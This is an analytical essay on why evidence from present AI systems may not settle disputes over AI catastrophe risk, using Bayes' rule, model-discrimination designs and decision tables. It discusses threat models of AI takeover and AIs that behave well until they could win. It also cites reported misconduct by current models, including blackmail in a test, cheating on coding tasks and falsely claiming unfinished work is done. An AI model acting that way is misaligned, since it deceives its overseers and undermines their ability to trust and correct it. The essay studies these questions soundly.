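# Why near-term observations carry little information about long-run AI catastrophe risk

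## The claim that present evidence cannot settle the dispute

In debates over the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a catastrophe means that AI causes human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A person's risk estimate is the probability they give to such a catastrophe by a stated date. Well-informed people give very different estimates. One would naturally expect the differences to shrink with time, because AI companies release new systems every few months and outside researchers test them, so a forecaster with a mistaken picture of AI should repeatedly be surprised.

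There is an argument that near-term evidence will not settle the dispute, or not soon enough to help. The people involved disagree mainly about AI far more powerful than today's, and they expect much the same from the weaker systems that will come first. If so, years of watching those systems could leave the disagreement roughly where it is now. This matters for policy as well as forecasting, because waiting for clearer evidence before acting makes sense only if that evidence will arrive in time.

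The danger threshold is the level of capability at which an AI, or a group of AIs, could succeed in a catastrophic takeover if it tried. A sub-critical system is one below that level. The threshold depends partly on the world around the AI, such as how well people have secured their computers and how much of the economy they have already handed over to machines. A system that is sub-critical today might not be if someone released it unchanged into a more automated world.

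A signpost is an observable event that people agree in advance to treat as evidence about the risk, such as an AI company announcing that AI now does nearly all of its research. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's risk estimate. A signpost need not be a crux for anyone, because two people can agree that an event bears on the risk and still expect it to barely change their estimates.

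### Two disputes

Arguments about AI catastrophe often run together two questions: whether AI will soon pass the danger threshold, and what will happen if it does.

The main opposing positions on speed are the fast-progress view and the normal-technology view. The best-known statement of the fast-progress view is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) splits the view into three claims: AI will probably do most of the work of building better AI within a few years, the resulting feedback loop will quickly produce systems well beyond the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task, and those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive.

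The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the normal-technology view in the same month, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world greatly but gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, compares the scale of the change to that of the industrial revolution. In their account, the change is gradual because so much has to happen outside the laboratory before people can rely on a new system, including adoption by institutions and learning from real-world use.

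The other dispute is about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Alignment pessimists expect AI trained by present methods to turn against human interests once it is powerful enough. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training gives an AI preferences that nobody can predict and that are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". They argue that an AI able to act on such preferences would kill everyone as a side effect.

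Alignment optimists expect ordinary training, testing and repair to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that training directly adjusts, in fine detail, the network that produces an AI's behavior, so developers mostly get what they train for. They also expect AI to gain power through many intermediate stages, and people to be able to find and fix faults at each one. They say this is how OpenAI's language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

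A position on one dispute does not determine a position on the other. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will soon be powerful enough to take over, but they do not share Barnett's optimism about alignment. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors, they agreed that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. The two groups disagree about how much that matters. Narayanan and Kapoor think other means of controlling AI will help manage the problem, while the *AI 2027* group expects those means to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

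Some arithmetic shows why it helps to keep the disputes apart. If a catastrophe requires AI past the danger threshold, then

risk estimate = P(AI passes the threshold by the date) × P(catastrophe, given that it does).

Suppose an alignment optimist thinks AI has a 50 percent chance of passing the threshold and a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, while a pessimist puts these probabilities at 10 percent and 50 percent. Both have a risk estimate of 5 percent, and in a survey they would seem to agree. Now suppose that rapid progress persuades both of them that AI has an 80 percent chance of passing the threshold. The optimist's risk estimate rises to 8 percent and the pessimist's to 40 percent. The evidence has settled their dispute over speed, but their risk estimates are now 32 points apart.

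### How far below the threshold AI is in late 2026

AI systems can now do some things that very few people can do, but they do some ordinary work badly. In November 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. As Williams notes, AI systems have found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software this year, and the length of the software tasks that the best systems succeed at half the time has doubled every three to four months since 2024. But when Hong (2026) gave six leading models real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none met Epoch's standard for an employee. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),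 the evaluation nonprofit METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

It is hard to say how far AI remains below the danger threshold, partly because nobody has seen a system cross it. There is some agreement that recent models were below it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's judgment that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. There is little agreement about the remaining distance. In *AI #195* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that AIs capable of overthrowing governments might arrive within a year if trends continue, but also that they might not.

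Much of the disagreement is about which measurements to trust. Most tests use tasks with clear answers, because a computer can mark them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared projections from such tests with data on how AI performs inside two leading companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected task length was 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times the length in Google's. Robert Wiblin lists the nature of this gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting human-level AI.

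People who expect the threshold soon put more weight on the pace of AI research. METR's researchers estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and they tentatively attributed most of the gain to AI assistance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that AI could be fully improving itself in less than a year. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the tests. Outsiders cannot easily narrow that range because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared with most of its most informative evidence redacted at Anthropic's request.

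### The argument

The case that present evidence cannot settle these disputes rests on four premises.

1. An AI catastrophe requires an AI system, or a group of systems, past the danger threshold.
2. The rival views predict similar behavior from sub-critical systems.
3. An observation favors one view over another only to the extent that the two views gave it different probabilities.
4. Until AI passes the threshold, sub-critical systems are the only AI systems anyone can observe.
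5. So observations made before AI passes the threshold do not favor either view by much.

The conclusion that present evidence cannot settle the dispute gives no reason to think the risk is either high or low, and it leaves people near their initial estimates. It is troubling because the most decisive observation would be how AI behaves once it could take over, and if the pessimists are right, that observation would come too late to help prevent a catastrophe.

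The same premise also limits the argument's scope. Terrorists might use a sub-critical system to help make a biological weapon, or a government might use one to make its rule permanent. Either could amount to an AI catastrophe on the definition above without any AI taking over. The argument does not apply to evidence about such harms, which could accumulate in the ordinary way.

The argument depends mainly on the premise that the rival views predict similar behavior. On speed, this premise has unusually good support, because both camps have said so themselves. In the joint statement in Asterisk, they broadly agreed that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, as well as they can, but faster and cheaper. Some of them had earlier spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the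 near term and found none. AI might reach strong AGI before or after it reaches the danger threshold, but both lie beyond present systems. More recently, in his 2026 talk, Narayanan defended the normal-technology view as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity intervenes, such as AI that improves itself. A believer in fast progress can accept nearly everything that view implies about the years before the discontinuity.

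The premise is weaker for alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish sharply between the time before an AI could defeat humanity and the time after, and they regard good behavior before that point as a poor guide to behavior after it. Barnett and colleagues reject this distinction. They point out that Microsoft is already hard to shut down yet cannot take over the world, and they expect AI systems to spend a long time in a similar position, where people can observe and correct their faults. Yudkowsky and Soares still treat present behavior as relevant. They list six kinds of misconduct by current chatbots, including blackmail in a test and cheating on coding tasks, as what one would expect from their theory. Barnett and colleagues answer that this misconduct looks human rather than alien. Both sides therefore think today's systems provide some evidence, but they disagree even about whether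 those systems are aligned. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* criticizes AIs for overselling their work and claiming to have finished when they have not, while noting that many employees of AI companies consider the same systems well aligned.

Hardly anyone disputes the premise about probabilities, which follows from the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, but people easily forget it. An event can surprise everyone without favoring any view, if all the rival views made it equally unlikely. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, interest in the normal-technology view surged. Narayanan and Kapoor questioned this shift in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, asking how reliable people's evidence could have been if one update to one product changed their minds about the whole course of AI.

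### Three strengths of the conclusion

People who make this argument draw conclusions of quite different strength from it, and an objection that defeats one may leave another standing.

The weak form of the claim is that the absence of an AI catastrophe so far shows little about the risk. It needs only the premise that a catastrophe requires AI past the threshold. No AI has passed it, so pessimists and optimists alike should have expected no catastrophe yet. Serious objections to this form are hard to find, but it covers very little evidence. Barnett and colleagues say that people rarely, if ever, catch current AIs plotting to kill everyone. That is a different observation from the absence of a catastrophe, because a weak system with hostile aims might plot and fail.

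The moderate form of the claim is that present systems are only weak evidence about later ones. It covers everything researchers can measure in a sub-critical system, including how it behaves in tests and how that behavior changes from one model to the next. Yudkowsky and Soares take roughly this position when they call language models "noisy sources of evidence", arguing that a chatbot repeatedly trained to sound friendly will sound friendly whatever else is true of it. Because the moderate form is about degree, it could hold for some observations and fail for others. For example, researchers may learn a good deal from a well-designed experiment but almost nothing from casual experience with a chatbot.

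The 2023 essay *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* most plainly states the strong form of the claim, that present systems are evidence of nearly nothing. Its argument depends on the premise that today's language models and the AI people fear are different kinds of thing. According to the essay, language models cannot plan in secret toward goals in the world. This makes them safe but also keeps them from doing what the most capable humans do, so a developer who removes the limit on capability also removes the safety. When readers challenged the essay, its author conceded that the title might not have been the most accurate, but mostly stood by it. One of those readers did not dispute the more modest claim that the good behavior of ordinary chatbots is weak evidence about more powerful systems, and objected only to concluding from this that they provide "nearly no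 data".

Events since 2023 have made the strong form of this claim harder to defend. The essay included a forecast that language models would not produce "stellar scientific discoveries", but systems descended from them are now proving famous theorems. These systems may be doing so without any secret planning, which would mean that capability and danger are less closely linked than the essay suggested. If they have instead begun to acquire the dangerous ability, researchers can already study an early version of what people fear. A defender could reply that the essay was about AI that invents new fields of science by itself, and that proving a theorem, even the Riemann hypothesis, falls short of that.

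## How much an observation can change a forecast or a decision

One can use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, to calculate how much evidence it would take to settle a dispute and whether that evidence would change what anyone does.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule is simplest when one states beliefs as odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 20 percent corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio of an observation is how many times more probable it is on one hypothesis than on another. The rule is then

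new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

An observation that both hypotheses made equally probable has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds alone.

Suppose Ann puts the risk at 20 percent and Bob puts it at 0.12 percent, the median estimates of the worried and doubtful groups in a study by the Forecasting Research Institute. Ann's odds are 0.25 and Bob's are about 0.0012, so hers are about 208 times his. They then both see something they consider ten times more probable if a catastrophe is coming than if it is not, which multiplies each person's odds by ten. Ann's odds rise to 2.5, a probability of about 71 percent, and Bob's rise to 0.012, or about 1.2 percent. Her odds are still about 208 times his, but the gap between their estimates has grown from about 20 percentage points to about 70.

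Reassuring evidence of the same strength would take Ann down to 2.4 percent and Bob to 0.012 percent. They would be about two points apart, but the ratio of their odds would be unchanged. So whether shared evidence seems to bring people together depends partly on the scale. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, writes the rule with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition, so the same evidence moves Ann and Bob the same distance on that scale. Their percentages come together only when the evidence is strong enough to push both toward 0 or 100. A likelihood ratio of 100,000, for example, would put both above 99 percent.

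These calculations assume that Ann and Bob agree on the likelihood ratio, but they may not. The probability of an observation given a catastrophe is an average over the many ways a catastrophe could come about, and they may weight those ways differently. Suppose testers catch an AI deceiving them. If Ann thinks a dangerous AI would probably show its hostility early, and Bob thinks it would probably hide it, she will treat the discovery as stronger evidence than he does. Shared evidence changes the ratio of their odds only when their likelihood ratios differ.

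### What a person can expect from future evidence

Under Bayes' rule, a person's present estimate of a risk equals the average of her possible future estimates, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. If she knew that next year's evidence would raise her estimate, she would already have a reason to raise it now. So people who say they expect to become more worried as AI improves are being inconsistent if they mean that their estimate will rise on average.

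Suppose a warning sign would appear in 60 percent of the worlds heading for catastrophe and 5 percent of the safe ones, a likelihood ratio of 12. Ann, whose estimate of the risk is 20 percent, gives the sign a 16 percent chance of appearing (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05). Her estimate rises to 75 percent if it appears and falls to about 9.5 percent if it does not. She will probably become a little less worried and may become much more worried, but the probability-weighted average of the two estimates is still 20 percent.

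Ann can, however, expect Bob's estimate to rise. She thinks the sign is more probable than he does, so she expects his estimate to average 0.27 percent afterward, more than double its present value. Bob gives the sign only a 5 percent chance of appearing, so he expects Ann's estimate to fall to 13 percent on average. Liang presents a general version of this result, which the economists Kartik, Lee and Suen proved in 2021. When higher signals consistently point toward higher values of the unknown quantity, and one person's initial beliefs lean consistently higher than the other's, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other closer to their own view. Liang adds that only one of them can be right.

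The same averaging limits how far a person can expect to move. Suppose someone's estimate is now p, and consider the chance, by her own reckoning, that it will ever reach some higher value q. Imagine that she stops updating as soon as her estimate reaches q, and otherwise carries on until the evidence runs out. Her final estimate must still average p. It is at least q in the cases where she reached q, and at least zero in all the others. So p is at least q times the chance of reaching q, which means that

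chance of ever reaching q ≤ p/q.

Bob's present estimate is 0.12 percent, so the probability that it will rise to Ann's 20 percent can be at most 0.12/20, or 0.6 percent. If he thinks such a rise is more likely than that, his present estimate is too low to be consistent with that belief.

A quantity is a martingale if its expected future value always equals its present value. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Merging of Opinions* points out that a person's updated probabilities are a martingale, and so is the accumulated likelihood ratio if the hypothesis in its denominator is true. The ratio starts at 1, so if no catastrophe is coming, the chance that misleading evidence ever pushes it to 208 is at most 1/208, or about 0.48 percent. This explains Bob's limit, since he can allow 0.12 percent for true warnings and 0.48 percent for false alarms.

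Ann's limits are very different. She can think there is up to about a 20 percent chance that Bob will one day reach her present estimate, since she thinks a catastrophe is that likely and the evidence might reveal it in advance. She can also think there is up to an 80 percent chance that her own estimate will fall to 0.12 percent. So Ann can consistently expect that she will probably end up agreeing with Bob, while Bob must think it very unlikely that he will end up agreeing with her.

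These figures are upper limits, and a person gets near them only if the evidence will eventually be nearly decisive. If the warning sign were the only evidence Bob would ever see, his estimate could rise no higher than 1.4 percent, so he would have no chance of reaching 20 percent.

### Two curves that part above the threshold

A simple model shows how much evidence people could gather below the danger threshold. Suppose two theories each predict a curve for how some measurable tendency of AI systems, such as how often they disobey instructions in tests, changes with capability. The two curves are nearly identical below the threshold and diverge above it. Each observation gives the height of the true curve plus normally distributed (bell-shaped) random noise.

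What matters is the gap between the curves compared with the size of the noise. If d is the gap in standard deviations of the noise, each observation adds on average

d²/2

to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favor of the true theory. Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968), in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, use this average gain as their measure of the information in an experiment. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

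Suppose the curves are 0.1 standard deviations apart below the threshold. Each observation there yields 0.005 nats on average, which multiplies the odds by 1.005. Reaching a likelihood ratio of 20, or about 3 nats, would take about 600 independent observations, and moving Bob from 0.12 percent to 20 percent would take nearly 1,100. If the curves are three standard deviations apart above the threshold, a single observation there yields 4.5 nats on average, more than all 600 observations below it. The average yield is proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap below the threshold to 0.05 would raise the number of observations needed for a ratio of 20 from 600 to 2,400.

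The figure of 600 is also only an average. After that many observations, there is still about a one in nine chance that the evidence favors the false theory. Meeter and colleagues ran simulations in which an experimenter had to match three known averages to three normal populations. The experimenter stopped when the best hypothesis was 99 times as likely as its nearest rival. In one set of 200 runs, the experimenter needed 191 observations on average, but some runs took fewer than 100 and at least one took 674.

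The calculation also assumes that the observations are independent, which is often a bigger problem than their number. Suppose every measurement shares an unknown bias, perhaps because all the tests use the same kind of task. If the bias has a standard deviation of s, in the same units as d, then n observations yield on average

d² / (2(s² + 1/n))

nats in total. More observations shrink the 1/n, which comes from the noise, but not the s². However many observations one makes, the total never exceeds d²/(2s²). If the bias is typically as large as the gap, so that both s and d are 0.1, the limit is half a nat, which multiplies the odds by about 1.65. In that case 600 observations multiply the odds by about 1.5 instead of 20, and a million would barely improve on that.

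Measurements of AI often share biases. In Naam's comparison of benchmark projections with companies' own data, for example, adding more tasks with clear answers would not have revealed how much worse the systems do at messy work. Running one test thousands of times on one model shows only how that model does on that test. In the example above, no amount of repetition could supply the 3 nats, but six kinds of evidence with unrelated biases, each measured thoroughly, would together do so. Researchers who want to tell the theories apart would therefore do better to vary their methods than to enlarge a single benchmark.

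Theories can also be harder to tell apart because neither is exactly right. In *Robust discrimination designs*, Wiens (2009) compared two standard curves that both rise and then level off, and that are never much more than 0.04 apart. He calculated how often a test with 20 observations and a 10 percent false alarm rate would detect that one curve was true. The test succeeded 73 percent of the time with noise of 0.1, but only 14 percent of the time with noise of 1, which is hardly better than guessing. When Wiens allowed for small unknown errors in both curves, the 73 percent fell to 54 percent in the worst case, even with observations chosen to guard against such errors.

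### Choosing observations that tell theories apart

Since the 1960s, statisticians have studied how to choose observations that distinguish between rival models. *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization* (Mogalle, Seufert and colleagues, 2022) traces this work back to Hunter and Reiner, who proposed fitting both models to the existing data and taking the next observation where the fitted models differ most. If the noise is the same everywhere, d²/2 is also largest there.

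Box and Hill developed a method that allows the noise to vary and can compare more than two models. They start with a probability for each model and choose the experiment they expect to most reduce the uncertainty about which is true. They measure this uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when all the models are equally probable. The exact reduction is hard to calculate, so they maximize an upper bound on it.

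Meeter and colleagues show that when there are only two models, the bound is the product of the models' probabilities multiplied by a measure of how well the experiment separates them. The probabilities affect how much an experiment is worth but not which experiment is best. Ann and Bob would therefore choose the same next experiment by this method even though they disagree strongly about the risk, and Ann would value it about 130 times as highly as Bob would.

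Choosing observations well can greatly reduce the number needed. In another of Meeter and colleagues' simulations, an experimenter had to find the one coin in a set that landed heads 45 percent of the time instead of 50. With three coins, this took about 1,500 tosses on average when the experimenter used the earlier tosses to choose the next coin, and 2,700 when the experimenter chose coins at random. With twelve coins, the averages were about 6,000 and 24,000.

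But supporters of a theory can often adjust it to fit new results. In 1975 Atkinson and Fedorov proposed a criterion for choosing observations that allows for this. They assume that one model is true and choose the observations that leave the largest average squared gap between the two models' predictions after the rival's parameters have been adjusted to make that gap as small as possible. Dette and Titoff (2009), in *Optimal discrimination designs*, show that when the models differ only slightly, this choice also gives the standard statistical test its best chance of distinguishing them.

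They work through an example that fits this problem surprisingly well. The true curve is 1 + x + x³, the rival model is any straight line, and the experimenter can observe x anywhere from −1 to 1. The closest line has a slope of 1.75 and is never more than 0.25 from the curve. The gap is that large only at −1, −½, ½ and 1, so the experimenter should observe only at those points. If the experimenter can observe only from −½ to ½, a different line fits the curve much better, and the largest gap falls to about 0.03, one eighth of its former size. Since information depends on the square of the gap, the experimenter needs 64 times as many observations to learn as much. Losing the outer half of the range makes it far harder to tell the curve from a line because that is where the curve bends most.

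In the dispute about AI, the theories differ most about systems past the danger threshold, and by all of these methods the most useful observations would be of those systems, if that were possible. The methods can still help rank the experiments that are feasible now. An experimenter can vary much besides capability, including how a model is trained and what opportunities it has to misbehave, and the theories may differ more about the effects of these changes than about ordinary use. As Mogalle and colleagues note, Atkinson and Fedorov's criterion requires no data, only a definite version of one model and a statement of how far the other can adjust. Two camps willing to write these down could check in advance whether any feasible experiment would distinguish their theories. The criterion is zero if one camp's theory can adjust to fit every feasible result.

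### Whether opinions must eventually merge

In 1962 Blackwell and Dubins proved that two people who start with different beliefs but see the same endless stream of data will almost certainly come to give nearly the same probabilities to all future events. This holds if neither gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that this condition is also essentially necessary. If one person is certain that a coin lands heads 30 percent of the time and another is certain that it lands heads 75 percent of the time, no number of tosses will change either mind. Similarly, someone whose risk estimate is exactly zero will never raise it, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

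Ann and Bob are not certain of anything, so the theorem may well apply to them. But it is about an endless stream of data and gives no date by which they will agree. Until then, people can agree almost completely about what will happen next and still disagree about the long run. QuantEcon illustrates this with two people watching a coin that lands heads 65 percent of the time. One initially expects heads on 11 percent of tosses and the other on 89 percent. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point, but their probabilities for some statements about the long run still differ by 23 points.

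Agreement can take even longer if one person initially thought the truth very improbable. In the same lecture, the coin's true rate of heads varied from run to run, and low rates were the most common, as the person who expected few heads believed. After 2,000 tosses, the largest difference between the two people's probabilities still averaged 30 points. Agreement was slowest when the coin almost never landed heads, because the person who expected many heads had given such coins very little probability. Disagreement can also grow before it shrinks. In a small example from QuantEcon, the first observation increases disagreement on average, and the second removes it.

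For AI, the main difficulty is that the most useful observations may come too late. People can learn which of two theories is true only if the theories give different probabilities to what people observe, a condition Liang calls identifiability. If the two curves were identical below the threshold, Ann and Bob could come to agree completely about the result of every test on a sub-critical system while her odds of catastrophe remained 208 times his. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem would still hold, and Ann's and Bob's opinions might merge soon after AI passed the threshold, when they could see what it did.

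### When a signpost changes a decision

People often want evidence to help them decide what to do, and the size of the change in their estimates can be a misleading measure of how much it helps. Suppose that a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and that a precaution causing a loss of 50 would certainly prevent it. The precaution is worth taking if the probability of catastrophe is above 50/1,000, or 5 percent. Suppose also that both sides accept the warning sign described earlier as a signpost, and that whenever it appears, people still have time to take the precaution. It appears in 60 percent of catastrophic worlds and in 5 percent of safe ones.

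A third forecaster, Carol, estimates the risk at 2 percent. The table shows each forecaster's estimate of the expected loss under three policies.

| | Ann | Carol | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate now | 20% | 2% | 0.12% |
| Estimate if the signpost appears | 75% | 20% | 1.4% |
| Estimate if it does not | 9.5% | 0.9% | 0.05% |
| Cost of never acting | 200 | 20 | 1.2 |
| Cost of acting only if it appears | 88 | 11 | 3 |
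| Cost of acting now | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The signpost changes only what Carol does. She would not act if she had no signpost to observe, but with one she acts if it appears, which reduces her expected cost from 20 to 11. Ann's estimate stays above 5 percent even if the signpost does not appear, so she acts either way. Bob never acts, because his estimate stays below 5 percent even if it does appear. With these costs, the signpost can change the decisions only of people whose estimates start between about 0.4 and 11 percent.

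The signpost would still raise Ann's estimate more than Carol's, by 55 points compared with 18. Forecasting researchers call the expected movement in one person's estimate the value of information, and the expected narrowing of the gap between two people's estimates the value of discrimination. A signpost with a high value of information can still be useless to someone deciding whether to act, and one with a low value can matter, because a small change is enough to alter the decision of someone whose estimate is already close to 5 percent.

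Waiting for better evidence also fails as a neutral compromise between Ann and Bob, because both can reject it even if they agree completely about what the signpost means. Ann expects a loss of 88 from waiting for the signpost, compared with 50 from acting now, because in 40 percent of catastrophic worlds the signpost never comes in time. Bob expects a loss of 3 from promising to act on the signpost, compared with 1.2 from ignoring it, because nearly all of its appearances would be false alarms.

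Timing also matters to Carol. If the signpost appeared in time in only 30 percent of catastrophic worlds, it would save her about 3 units instead of 9. Below about 13 percent, she would be better off ignoring it. If the theories make different predictions only near the danger threshold, the clearest signposts will tend to appear late, when there may be no time left to act on them.

The cost of the precaution can matter more than any of this. If it cost 0.4 units instead of 50, it would be worth taking at any estimate above 0.04 percent. Even Bob's estimate would stay above that level if the signpost did not appear, so he would gain nothing by waiting for it. Ann, Carol and Bob would all take the precaution at once. Their disagreement about the risk affects what they should do only when a precaution is neither so cheap that all three would take it immediately nor so expensive that even Ann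 would always refuse it.

### Ranges in place of single probabilities

Some people object that nobody knows enough about AI catastrophe to give a single probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026) recommends reporting two numbers instead, belief and plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it. Lohn's example is a die with three visible faces, one of which has a star, and three hidden faces. The belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because at least one face has a star, and the plausibility is 4/6, because up to four faces might have one.

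People with very different states of knowledge can give the same risk estimate. An estimate of 25 percent could come from someone whose belief and plausibility are both 25 percent, or from someone with almost no evidence either way, whose belief is 0.1 percent and whose plausibility is 99.7 percent. Two people with very different estimates might agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. Lohn warns that belief and plausibility are not always lower and upper limits on a probability, especially when one combines the views of experts who contradict each other.

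The earlier calculations for Ann and Bob also apply to one person who says that the risk is between 0.12 and 20 percent, if their estimates can be treated as the limits of that range. Evidence ten times more probable if a catastrophe is coming would change the range to between 1.2 and 71 percent, which is wider than before. The range would include the 5 percent mark whether or not the signpost appeared, so this person would need another rule for deciding, such as preparing for the worst case in the range. If the range ran from 0 to 100 percent, no evidence short of proof would move either end under Bayes' rule.

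## Why behavior below the danger threshold may not carry over

The model of two curves assumed that the rival theories make nearly the same predictions about AI below the danger threshold and diverge above it. Alignment pessimists have reason to expect this pattern, since an AI that would turn on people if it could win has an incentive to behave well as long as it would lose. Until it could win, it may look much like an AI that would never turn on them.

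### Before and after

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish two periods. In the "before" period, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change its goals. In the "after" period, it could kill everyone if it preferred to. Developers can safely test their methods only in the first period, because a failed test in the second might kill everyone who could learn from it. The methods then have to work in the second period, in conditions where nobody has tried them.

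The supplement compares this to choosing a co-worker as dictator of a country. One could first make him mock dictator of a town and watch whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the real job, so his restraint shows little about what he would do with an army. Yudkowsky (2026) makes the same point about money in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion. Even if they do not change, they can work out when stealing is worthwhile.

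Such a test would be much better at catching petty thieves than patient ones. Suppose an honest borrower repays a small loan 99 percent of the time, a petty thief 50 percent, and a patient thief, who is waiting for the billion, 98 percent. Twenty repaid loans multiply the odds that the borrower is honest rather than a petty thief by more than 800,000, but the odds that the borrower is honest rather than a patient thief by only about 1.2. Tests of weak AI systems could likewise be very good at exposing careless misconduct but almost useless for detecting the kind of AI that pessimists fear most.

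### What would change at the threshold

The most important change past the danger threshold is that a takeover attempt would succeed. An AI that reasons correctly will conclude below the threshold that an attempt would fail and above it that an attempt would succeed, so its behavior could change completely while its aims stayed the same.

Researchers might try to solve this problem by convincing a weak AI that it could take over and then training it not to. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on an AI dumb enough to fall for the trick. They add that hearing about a weapon is noticeably different from having built one and understanding it in detail. The training would therefore have to carry over to AIs that people cannot fool.

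An AI with real power would also meet situations that its training could not include. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to Newtonian mechanics, which made very accurate predictions for centuries but fails at speeds close to that of light. The only early signs of this failure were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. But theories and machines often do work in new conditions. In the discussion below Boaz Barak's *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), one participant pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. New conditions matter only if they change something the behavior depends on. Another participant thought the ability to win was obviously such a change, because it gives an AI a reason to defect that it mostly lacked before. This participant could offer little further argument and called the disagreement "a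 brute difference in intuition".

The AI's mind may change as well. Thane Ruthenis notes in the 2023 essay *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* that people who reflect on their values often arrive at strange moral philosophies and ideologies, far from their original instincts. If a more capable AI did the same, earlier tests would have measured aims it no longer had. It might also build successors that work differently inside. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that any inference from the earlier minds to the later ones depends on an untested theory of how minds change.

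An AI could be sincere when researchers test it and still revise its aims later. A perfect method of reading an AI's thoughts would expose a hidden plan to wait for power, but not a change of mind that hadn't happened yet. However, a sincere AI has no particular reason to change at the danger threshold. It might meet a new situation or rethink its aims much earlier, while people could still see the result and respond.

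### Two statements from 2022

The phrase "first critical try" comes from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. It refers to the first time people run an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if misaligned. Yudkowsky accepted that people could learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand. He thought most of the danger came from being unable to try again after a large enough mistake, and guessed that with unlimited retries people would find out what works within a hundred years.

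Yudkowsky claimed that people tend to find good methods late, not that alignment was impossible. For decades, most neural networks used a complicated mathematical function that passed training signals poorly through many layers. Researchers later adopted a much simpler function that works better. Yudkowsky expected the first critical try to rely on the equivalent of the older function, because nobody would have had time to discover the simple methods that work.

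In the same year, Soares predicted a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities would begin to generalize far beyond its training, letting it quickly master many fields. He expected that its alignment would not generalize with them. His main analogy was human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to pass on their genes, but once they were clever enough to invent contraception, they used it for their own purposes. Soares thought abilities would carry over because sound reasoning works in every field, whereas nothing comparable would pull an AI's aims back toward what its developers intended.

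Barnett and colleagues reject the analogy with evolution. They argue that natural selection can act only on the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life. Training an AI is more like bringing up a child, they say, because it acts directly on the network that produces the behavior. A person raised in a culture that universally condemns lending at interest will, in their view, very probably come to condemn it too. This is a good reason to think that training can instill particular values, but a weaker reason to think those values will survive a great change in circumstances. Christian Europe long condemned lending at interest and largely stopped as trade grew, although that took centuries.

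The two statements from 2022 rest on different assumptions, though people often treat them as one argument. Soares's sharp left turn involves a rapid gain in ability, but Yudkowsky's first critical try would still happen if AI improved slowly. Evidence of slow improvement therefore counts much more against Soares's prediction than against Yudkowsky's.

### Whether present models are the right kind of system

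Yudkowsky and Soares worry that an AI will behave differently when it gets the chance. Ruthenis's essay went further, arguing that the language models of 2023 lacked the kind of cognition that makes an AI dangerous. If so, even a complete understanding of their motives would reveal little about the AI people fear. Ruthenis compares studying them to studying gorilla brains to win moral philosophy debates against humans.

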